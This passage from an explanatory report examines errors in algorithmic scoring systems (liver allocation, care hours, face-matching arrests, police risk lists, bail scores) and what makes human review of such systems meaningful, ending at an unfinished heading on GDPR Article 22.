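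Younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60, according to NHS figures reported by the BBC and cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient groups, quotes someone who waited over three years and received a liver at 39: "I wasn't living; I was existing."

Responding to press coverage, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove the claim that young adults can't get a liver through the score, but judging whether they get a fair share would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

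Surgeons can override the score only by declining a liver. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), when an offer names a patient, the surgeon can either accept the liver for that patient or decline it. A surgeon who thinks a 30-year-old further down the list needs the liver more can't redirect it to her. Surgeons often decline livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records 69 patients who were offered 11 or more livers each.

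Doctors do have that discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which a nearby transplant centre allocates. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft official review of the scheme, calls this "a lifeline" for some patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. The override therefore mattered, but these livers carry about twice the risk of graft failure.

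The scheme may still have saved more lives overall than the system it replaced, and Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies that found it did. The official figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 6–12% in the years since. Even if that share had clearly fallen, one group could still have waited longer.

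The score also predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, and for about three years the scheme rarely allocated livers to people with cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant changed the calculation in 2022. The 2025 draft review recommended that the scheme also stop using age without adjustment, base its scores on need and let patients appeal against their priority. PSC Support backed these changes but noted that the scheme had not made some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier.

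### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to recommend their weekly hours of care. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups according to their answers to a questionnaire, and each group received a fixed number of hours. The nurse still visited and filled in the questionnaire, but she could no longer adjust the hours.

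Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The assessor mentioned earlier, who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, worked in the same programme. A nurse with discretion could have looked at the patient and restored the hours.

State officials argued that nurses had been inconsistent, so two people with the same needs could receive different hours of care. This is a fair objection to unrestricted discretion, but the software also made errors, which came to light only when Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. It did not properly account for diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of it. Arkansas could have kept the algorithm as a starting point and let nurses depart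 from it with written reasons, which would also have helped reveal its errors.

### Finding the patients a score missed

The most direct way to find false negatives is to examine a random sample of the people the score did not flag. Suppose a care-management programme leaves out 9,000 patients, of whom 90, or 1%, badly need help. A nurse who examines 300 of them at random will find three on average, and has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she finds none, the true rate is probably below 1%. Sampling can show that the score needs fixing, but it does little for the other 87 patients until someone fixes it. The programme could find more of them with the same number of examinations by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, or in groups it suspects the score is missing.

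In an outcome audit, the hospital lists everyone who suffered the harm the score was meant to prevent and checks how many of them the score had flagged. The Michigan team found the 1,709 missed sepsis cases this way. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they compared the scores with patients' blood pressure and blood sugar instead of their bills. An outcome audit is often cheaper than fresh examinations because the records already exist.

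The records can miss the same patients as the score, though. The 2026 sepsis study counted a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis both the model and the staff missed. Treatment can also hide who was at risk. Narayanan and colleagues describe an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had sent such patients to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that relied on the model could have stopped giving these patients the intensive care that kept them alive.

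Neither check is fast enough for a patient who is already deteriorating, so hospitals also need a way for patients to ask for a review. In England, Martha's Rule lets patients and their families request an urgent assessment by a different clinical team, whatever the patient's score. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after doctors failed to act on her parents' concerns.

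A patient can challenge a score only if she knows it exists. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, learned of the transplant benefit score by accident. She worked out how it treated younger people only after finding a web app, built by a surgeon's team, that calculates the score. Patients the care-management algorithm did not flag had no such tool, and a woman whose police score puts her at low risk from a violent partner may not know she has a score.

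## Face matching, police risk lists and bail scores

Police use face-matching software to identify suspects, and risk scores to estimate who will become violent. Courts use similar scores to help decide whom to jail before trial. A false positive can put an innocent person in a cell for months, while a false negative can lead police to leave a woman unprotected from a partner who goes on to kill her.

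### From a photograph to an arrest

A face search begins with a probe image, typically a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for every photo in a database called the gallery. It gives each photo a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones as candidates. An examiner may then pick one as a lead. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, calls choosing the wrong person a false positive identification.

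A face search always ranks some photo first, even when the gallery doesn't include the suspect. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out that any candidate is then the wrong person. When the gallery does include the suspect, and both the suspect's gallery photo and the image being searched are good, the search usually finds the right person. But if the image is a camera still that is blurred or taken from above, a stranger's photo can score higher than the suspect's.

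Large galleries make this worse because they contain more people who look like the suspect. Suppose one person in 100,000 resembles a particular burglar closely enough to pass the threshold. A gallery of 24,000 people has about a 21% chance of containing such a lookalike. A gallery of 19 million people would contain about 190 of them, so if the burglar were also there, he would be one of about 191 candidates. The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million mugshots. Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, has more than 60 billion images from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*.

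Detectives commonly follow up a lead by comparing the two photos themselves or by showing the candidate's photo to a witness in a lineup. Neither check is independent of the search, because the software chose the candidate for looking like the suspect. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time, an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, and an innocent man suspected for some other reason 5% of the time. If police suspected the man for another reason, the witness is 16 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and the pick would raise a 50% probability of guilt to 94%. If a face search produced him, the witness is only 1.33 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty, and the pick would raise the same 50% to 57%.

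Argueta and Bowyer (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested people on lineups in which the "suspect" was always an innocent person whose face was the top-ranked wrong match from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. People picked the innocent face more often, and with more confidence, when it came from a larger gallery. A witness's confidence may therefore depend more on the size of the database than on the strength of the evidence.

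### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used false identification to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a photo through Clearview AI, which returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective compared her driving licence and social media pictures with images of the suspect and concluded that her features, build and hair matched. On 14 July US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting a neighbour's children.

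Fargo's police chief admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that West Fargo had searched with the photo on a fake ID. The detective had assumed that it used the banks' surveillance pictures. A fraudster can put anyone's photo on a card, so even a correct match would have identified only the person in the photo, who may not have been the person at the counter.

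West Fargo's detectives thought they had too little evidence to charge anyone. Lipps has since sued, alleging that the Fargo detective knew she lived in Tennessee and didn't fit the suspect's physical description, and that he failed to disclose where the match had come from (Carmenaty, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*). According to FindLaw, a prosecutor found probable cause to arrest her and a judge agreed. If the detective did leave out those facts, neither the prosecutor nor the judge had much chance of catching the mistake.

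Fargo police first interviewed Lipps five months after her arrest. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, then about eight weeks in North Dakota because she couldn't post a $100,000 bond. FindLaw attributes the long wait to her challenge to the transfer, while Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) mentions probation issues in Tennessee. According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, the police chief said nobody had told his department she was in custody.

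Her lawyer asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes and depositing cheques in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve. By then she had spent 163 days in custody and lost her home and car. Fargo denies her claims and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit.

### Kimberlee Williams

In December 2019 a woman impersonated a customer at a SunTrust bank in Maryland and withdrew about $17,000. The bank's investigator posted security camera stills on CrimeDex, a network where police and corporate investigators share tips. Another member ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator passed the name to Montgomery County police, but didn't say who had run the search or how many other candidates it had returned.

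One detective saw the problem and wrote that the police needed "a separate verification". The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2026), which represents Williams, found no sign that anyone carried one out. Another detective compared the stills with photos from her earlier arrests, decided that they showed the same woman and applied for charges without mentioning the face search. A court official approved the charges. Police in two other counties also charged her, in cases that began with the same search. They relied on the same investigator's identification and looked at the photos themselves.

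Two of the forces also cited her convictions for writing bad cheques. Such a record is weak confirmation of a match if the search used arrest photos, because everyone in the gallery has been arrested before.

Officers arrested Williams in June 2021 at the gate of an army base, where her daughter was delivering food. The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post article, reports that an officer told her in the police interview, "It's very obvious it's you." Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, compared the photos for the newspaper and found obvious differences in the nose, eyes and moles.

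Williams's Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the frauds, and her daughters could vouch for her. The counties dropped their cases one after another, so she stayed in jail for six months. Police in Anne Arundel, one of the other two counties, say they independently corroborate outside tips and that a judicial officer reviews every charge. In this case they did little more than look again at the same resemblance. The bank's investigator hadn't told Anne Arundel's police about the face search, so they couldn't have told the judicial officer.

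### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police had used facial recognition software to match footage of the burglar with Choudhury's photo in the national database. Officers then compared the images themselves and also judged them a match. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury thought the burglar looked about ten years younger than him. The burglar had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard.

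Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for almost ten hours. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the pictures that he was the wrong man. Their colleagues had made a similar comparison before the arrest and got it wrong. His solicitor, Gould, argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that these colleagues saw two Asian men, missed the differences between them, and didn't allow for the database photo being more than four years old. Police had taken that photo during an earlier wrongful arrest, and they have now added a second photo to the database.

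Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying it rested on the officers' own visual assessment. The force also conceded that bias in the technology might have contributed. But an officer told Choudhury that there was no need to raise his case so that others could learn from it, since senior staff were already reviewing face matching.

### Counting the wrongful arrests

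Published counts of wrongful arrests in the United States differ mainly because new cases keep emerging. The Washington Post had documented eight by January 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* called Lipps at least the ninth. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, published a list of 14 names that includes Lipps and Williams.

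CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) reported a lawsuit over an arrest in Jacksonville Beach. The case appears to be on the ACLU's list already, although the plaintiff's first name and the date differ. The list doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky jailed in 2024 over a forged cheque. His case, described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), brings the known total of such arrests to at least 15.

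The real number is probably higher. Williams didn't learn for years that a face search had led to her arrest, and other people may never find out. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests have followed a face search.

A witness had picked the innocent person from a photo lineup in at least seven of the ACLU's cases. Detectives also overlooked differences that had nothing to do with faces. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for.

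### Unequal errors in Britain

Most of the Americans on the ACLU's list are Black, and British tests suggest one reason why errors may affect some racial groups more than others. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), a government research institute, tested the algorithm that British police use for about 25,000 searches of the national database a month. It measured how often a search gave a false lead by returning a candidate when the person wasn't in the database. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 5.5% for Black faces.

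The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76, according to figures Gould quotes. Choudhury belonged to two of the groups with high rates, so he was much more likely to be a false match than an older white man. This doesn't prove that bias caused his arrest, since the software also returns white lookalikes.

Police had a reason to tolerate these errors. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found that forces had complained because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and were then allowed to use the less accurate one. Some of the extra leads may have solved crimes, but the harm fell mainly on innocent Black and Asian people, who hadn't been consulted. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO,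 the data protection regulator, its deputy commissioner said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database. Equal error rates would be fairer, but they wouldn't prevent cases like that of Williams, who is white.

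### What a match can justify

The police have a good case for using face matching to generate leads. When the only evidence is a camera still, detectives may otherwise have nobody to investigate. Britain's policing minister has called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. Police can also point out that officers, not the software, make arrests. Detroit's police chief blamed investigative lapses for Woodruff's arrest, as Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023) reports.

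Better detective work would probably have spared Lipps, Williams and Choudhury from wrongful arrest, but warning detectives has not been enough to ensure it. Tom's Hardware cites a 2024 ACLU finding that in at least five of seven wrongful arrests, police had received explicit warnings that a match doesn't amount to probable cause.

Some rules now go beyond warnings. Since 2024 Maryland has barred police from using a face match as the sole basis for an arrest. An officer who follows the match with a photo comparison might believe this satisfies the law, although the comparison adds almost nothing. Detroit adopted a stricter policy to settle a lawsuit by another wrongly arrested man. Police there can't seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup, and they need other reliable evidence against the person before they can hold the lineup. Indiana has a similar law on lineups.

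Bank records showing where Lipps bought cigarettes would meet Detroit's standard because they don't depend on her appearance. A fingerprint or phone data placing a suspect near the bank would also meet it.

Fargo's first response focused on who runs the search. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists the five requirements of a temporary March 2026 directive. Only criminal investigators may use the technology, a commander must approve and track each request, and only state or federal bodies may run the search. The last rule would have excluded West Fargo's match, but none of the five specifies what further evidence an officer needs before arresting someone.

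In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective go ahead. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and thought the court would probably have refused the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. For some uses, the EU requires two people to confirm a match, among other safeguards.

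### Chicago's list of people likely to be shot

Face matching concerns past crimes, but in 2013 Chicago's police began using an algorithm to predict who would be involved in shootings. The first version of its Strategic Subject List named 426 people, largely because police had arrested them alongside people who later became homicide victims. Police commanders received the names and were supposed to intervene, for instance by visiting people to warn them and offer social services.

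Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated this pilot in 2016. People on the list were no more or less likely to become shooting victims than a comparison group with similar histories, and the list had no detectable effect on the city's homicides. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on how to help the people listed, and the researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects after shootings.

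A comparison group can't show with certainty what would have happened without the list, because police may have known things about the people on it that weren't in the data. Some of the extra arrests may also have been justified. Even so, a programme meant to protect people seems mainly to have brought them more police attention.

The list also left out around 99% of the people killed in Chicago over the following year. The low base rate of homicide explains much of this. Chicago has about 2.7 million residents and had roughly 400 homicides that year, so someone with 100 times the average risk would have had about a 1.5% chance of being killed. If everyone on the list had faced that risk, only about six of them would have been killed and 420 would have survived.

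Later versions covered far more people. In 2017 the city released data showing scores of up to 500 for nearly 400,000 people. The scores used factors such as people's age at their latest arrest, previous arrests for violence and how often they had been shot, so a person could get a high score from being a victim. Chicago ended the programme in 2019. The city's inspector general later criticised the scores as unreliable and warned that they could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

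### Danger ratings for women in Spain

In Chicago, the obvious danger was that police would treat someone on the list as a criminal. With VioGén, which Spain's police have used since 2007, the danger is that the software will underestimate a woman's risk and police will protect her too little. VioGén rates how likely a woman who has reported violence by a current or former partner is to suffer more of it. An officer fills in 35 items about matters such as threats, weapons and the man's criminal record, and the software converts the answers into one of several risk levels. Women at the highest level can get round-the-clock protection, while those near the bottom mostly get advice and occasional contact with an officer.

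Officers can raise a VioGén rating if they think it is too low, but they can't lower it. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in The New York Times in 2024 that officers kept the rating about 95% of the time. In 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and he killed her about seven weeks later.

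At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women, or 56%, had received one of the two lowest risk ratings.

The ratings could still have contained useful information. Suppose that 85% of all the women assessed had one of the two lowest ratings. The other 15% would account for 44% of the deaths in the review, so each of them would have been about 4.4 times as likely to be killed as a woman with a low rating. But most of the deaths would have occurred in the low-rated group because it was so much larger. A police force that concentrates its protection on women with the highest ratings will miss the women killed in the low-rated group, even if the ratings are better than guesswork.

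Officers didn't correct every rating that was too low, but the fact that they kept 95% of the ratings doesn't prove they were careless. They would have kept the same share if 5% had been too low and they had corrected all of those. Unlike a detective with a doubtful face match, they could rarely wait for better evidence, because the woman might be going home that night.

The threshold from earlier, which weighs the harm from each kind of error, would be extremely low here. If giving a woman unnecessary protection does 1 unit of harm, and failing to prevent her death does 10,000, police should protect her whenever the chance of preventing a killing exceeds about 0.01%. That could include most women who report violence. Spain doesn't have enough officers to guard them all, so the police need some way to rank them. But the calculation supports giving everyone a basic level of protection instead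 of sending the lowest-rated women home with advice.

Spain has changed the system several times. In 2019 it added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, because the factors that predict another beating differ somewhat from those that predict a killing. In 2025 it introduced VioGén 2, which abolished the lowest rating, "unappreciated" risk, so every woman with an active case now has at least a low rating. The new label will save lives only if it brings more contact with the police, and someone rated low can still be in serious danger.

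### How bail and sentencing scores work

American courts use risk scores for people the police have arrested. Judges consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial. It is simple enough to calculate by hand and doesn't require an interview. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. The PSA produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for the risk of an arrest for a violent crime.

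Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has no convictions, but he is awaiting trial on another charge and missed one court date last year. For the risk of missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge and 2 for the missed date. The total of 3 converts to a score of 4 out of 6. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the missed date. That total of 6 also converts to a score of 4. Each court system then decides how to treat a 4, so one county might release him with a monthly phone call while another supervises him more closely.

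Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine* that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts have used for bail and sentencing, draws on a questionnaire of up to 137 items and rates people from 1 to 10. It is harder to check because its maker has published little about how it combines the answers. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the method found that something close to a simple weighted sum would produce similar scores.

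If a PSA score wrongly includes a missed court date, the defendant's lawyer can recalculate it in a minute, but a lawyer who finds a wrong answer on a COMPAS questionnaire can't tell how much it changed the score, because the formula is secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing despite this secrecy, provided that the scores didn't determine the sentence.

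Both tools predict better than chance, but not by much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. Given a random defendant who went on to fail and another who didn't, the tools would score the first higher 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger studies of sentencing tools found a range of 57% to 75%. Few studies checked whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, for example whether 10% of the people given a 10% risk of rearrest were rearrested.

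Detention also hides the tools' false positives. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't miss court or commit a crime on the street, so nobody finds out whether he would have. If a judge releases someone who then commits a murder, the mistake may make the news. Judges can override any of these scores and often do, but they see much more evidence of mistaken releases than of mistaken detentions.

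### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. They counted anyone with a medium or high score as higher risk. The table shows their results over two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those not rearrested whom COMPAS had rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
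| Share of those rearrested whom COMPAS had rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who were rearrested (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as similar white defendants to have had a higher-risk rating. COMPAS's maker, then called Northpointe, replied that the rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten people who received it in each group were rearrested. Both sets of figures were correct. The same conflict between precision and false positives arose with the Swedish benefits model.

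Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed why the two sides couldn't both get what they wanted. Let p be a group's base rate. If the tool flags a share T of the people who will be rearrested, it correctly flags p × T of the whole group. Precision fixes how many false flags accompany each correct one, namely (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing the false flags by the share of people who won't be rearrested, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

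false positive rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × T

If two groups have the same precision and the same T, only p / (1 − p) can differ in the formula, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 in the first and 300 in the second will be rearrested. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, with a precision of 60%. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who won't be rearrested, or 40%. In the second it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who won't be rearrested, or 17%.

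The tool's developer could make the false positive rates equal at 17% by flagging fewer people in the first group. But to keep precision at 60% as well, the tool would have to flag only about 129 of the 500 people in that group who will be rearrested, or 26%, while still flagging 60% of such people in the second group. A tool can have equal precision and equal rates of both kinds of error across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool makes no false positives. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities.

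The mathematics applies equally to judges who predict without software, and it doesn't settle which measure matters more. A judge comparing two defendants with the same score has reason to want the score to mean the same thing for each. An innocent defendant in jail cares more about how often the system detains people who would have done nothing wrong, and can fairly object that belonging to a group with more arrests isn't his fault.

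It also doesn't show that the base rates are correct. COMPAS's critics and defenders both counted arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another minor drug offence, but police patrol the first neighbourhood more and catch half of them there, compared with a quarter in the second. The measured base rates would be 20% and 10%, even though the true rates are the same. A tool that predicts arrests perfectly would then rate people in the first neighbourhood as riskier on average.

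The dispute also becomes less serious if a higher score leads to help instead of jail. Many people miss court because they forget the date or can't get there. In a New York City study, Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that text message reminders reduced missed court dates by about a fifth. If a court used the score only to decide who gets a reminder, a false positive would mean that a defendant received an unnecessary text.

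## What human review is and what makes it strong or weak

An organisation can claim that a human reviews an algorithm's output when a judge reads a defendant's file alongside a bail score, but also when a company doctor signs a batch of refusals without opening the patients' files, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. The person affected therefore learns very little from being told only that a human reviews every decision.

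Human review means that a person with the power to change the outcome examines the individual case. Someone who reads the file but can only send comments to the software team isn't reviewing the decision, and neither is someone who could change it but never looks at the case.

### Appeals, audits and supervision

Unlike a review, an appeal happens only if the affected person starts it. Suppose an agency's software wrongly proposes to stop a man's benefit. If the agency reviews every such proposal, an official has to open his file whether or not he complains. If it only offers appeals, he must first learn of the decision, understand it and meet the deadline. An appeal can include a review, because the official who hears it examines the individual case, but when an agency only offers appeals, people who don't appeal get no review.

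An audit examines a system's decisions as a group. In Sweden, comparing the parents selected by the benefits model with a random sample showed that the model selected too many women. A caseworker who opened one file at a time couldn't have seen this. But an audit doesn't by itself clear any of the people a system has selected. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that when reviewers check samples of past decisions, the harm may already have happened and errors outside the sample can go unnoticed.

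General supervision means watching the system run. If an agency loads the same tax file twice and the number of flags triples, a supervisor can stop the software before any letters go out, without reading any case files. The EDPS defines "human oversight" as active involvement in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary, which can include both supervision and case review. An organisation that promises human oversight may therefore supervise the system without having anyone review individual cases.

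### Eight ways review can be strong or weak

| | Weak review | Strong review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Months after the payment stops | Before anything happens to the person |
| Independence from the score | The reviewer sees the score first, in red | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the score |
| Evidence seen | The score alone | The whole file, and the person's own account if needed |
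| Time per case | Seconds | As long as the case requires |
| Competence | The reviewer couldn't decide the case without the software | The reviewer could decide it alone and knows where the software tends to fail |
| Power to override | Overriding needs permission or brings trouble | Overriding is as easy and safe as agreeing |
| Number of reviewers | One | Two or more who judge separately |
| If nobody reviews | The adverse decision takes effect | The person keeps the benefit, treatment or liberty |

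The timing of human review matters because, as the EDPS notes, software that picks people for arrest can harm them even if an officer later lets them go, as happened to Alvi Choudhury. Even a check just before the decision can come too late to help much if the software has already chosen which facts to present and suggested an answer.

More evidence lets a reviewer notice things the software can't. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) gives two examples in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft for organisations that design reviews. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person has a protected address. A phone call could settle either question. But a reviewer given hundreds of data points may overlook the important one, and the AP warns that asking for more information can seriously burden the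 person being assessed.

The competence a review needs can be hard to find in one person. A cancer specialist may be able to judge a scan but not know when the software misreads scans, while an engineer may have the opposite problem. AP suggests that the two work as a team in such cases.

Advisers in Poland's employment offices had the power to override an algorithm but rarely used it. Between 2014 and 2019, the algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category, but a handbook stated that the system recorded every change. In research cited by AP, one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An agency needs records of overrides to learn where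 its algorithm fails, but an adviser who agreed with a wrong category had nothing to explain. Asking for a sentence of reasons for every decision, including agreements, would have made the burden of agreeing and overriding more equal.

A second reviewer helps only if she judges the case independently. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of the software's errors. If they judge separately and the errors one misses are unrelated to those the other misses, only 9% will get past both. If the second reviewer defers to the first, 30% will. Separate judgement also helps less if both reviewers see the same misleading evidence, as when several detectives compared the same photographs of Kimberlee Williams. The agency must also decide what to do if the reviewers disagree. An innocent person is safer if either reviewer can stop an adverse decision than if both must object.

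The default matters most when there is a backlog. If 500 flagged claims are waiting for a reviewer who handles 100 a week, the last claimant waits five weeks, and the default determines whether they have an income during that time. In hospitals the safe default may be to act. If nobody has time to check a sepsis alert, assuming that the patient is well could be fatal.

Strength in one respect can't always make up for weakness in another. Suppose a reviewer has time to find the crucial letter in 90% of wrong cases, understands it in 80% of those, and feels free to override the decision in half of the cases where she understands it. She corrects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the errors. Giving her enough time to find every letter would raise this to only 40%, but removing her fear of overriding would raise it to 72%.

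The EDPS, drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, adds that the reviewer must want to protect the people affected, a condition that isn't in the table. A competent doctor with plenty of time could still approve wrong refusals if her bonus depends on savings.

### When the law counts a person's involvement

In the EU, a decision can be illegal if its human review is only token. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated ..." if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A separate directive contains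 a similar rule for the police.

An organisation can therefore avoid the restriction by having someone review each case before the decision, so it has a reason to use the cheapest reviewer it can find. European guidelines on Article 22 are meant to prevent this. In passages that AP quotes, they rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

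Regulators have not turned this into a precise test. AP instead offers questions, such as how many cases a reviewer must finish each day and whether she could make the decision without the algorithm. It says there is no ideal amount of time per case and that its questions are not a checklist. A five-minute minimum would probably be easier for organisations to follow, but it would be longer than needed to check for a missing signature and far too short to assess a disputed medical history. AP also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

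The SCHUFA case extended Article 22 to organisations that produce scores for others. A lender had refused a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA, the credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice recognised that people could be left without protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would owe no explanation if it didn't make the decision. The Court therefore treated the score itself as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

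By the same reasoning, a company that scores benefit claimants could be making the decisions if officials rely heavily on its scores. Frequent agreement with the scores doesn't prove that officials rely heavily on them, just as it didn't for the Spanish police who kept 95% of VioGén's ratings. A better test would be to give reviewers copies of old files that differ only in the score. If they refuse 80% of the files when the score is bad and 20% of the same files when it is good, the score alone changes the outcome in at least 60% of them.

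Britain rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. In the ICO's recruitment example, the manager would probably be meaningfully involved in assessing high scorers, but not in rejecting low scorers with one click. Whether a decision is solely automated matters less than in the EU, because the Act allows most such decisions if the organisation informs the person and provides human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face tighter limits.

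The EDPS goes further in its practical advice, which it says is not a legal interpretation. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it thinks the organisation should presume the decisions are automated and provide oversight accordingly. The organisation would then have to show that its reviewers make a difference. At present, a claimant who suspects token review may have no way of finding out how long anyone spent on their file.

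### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

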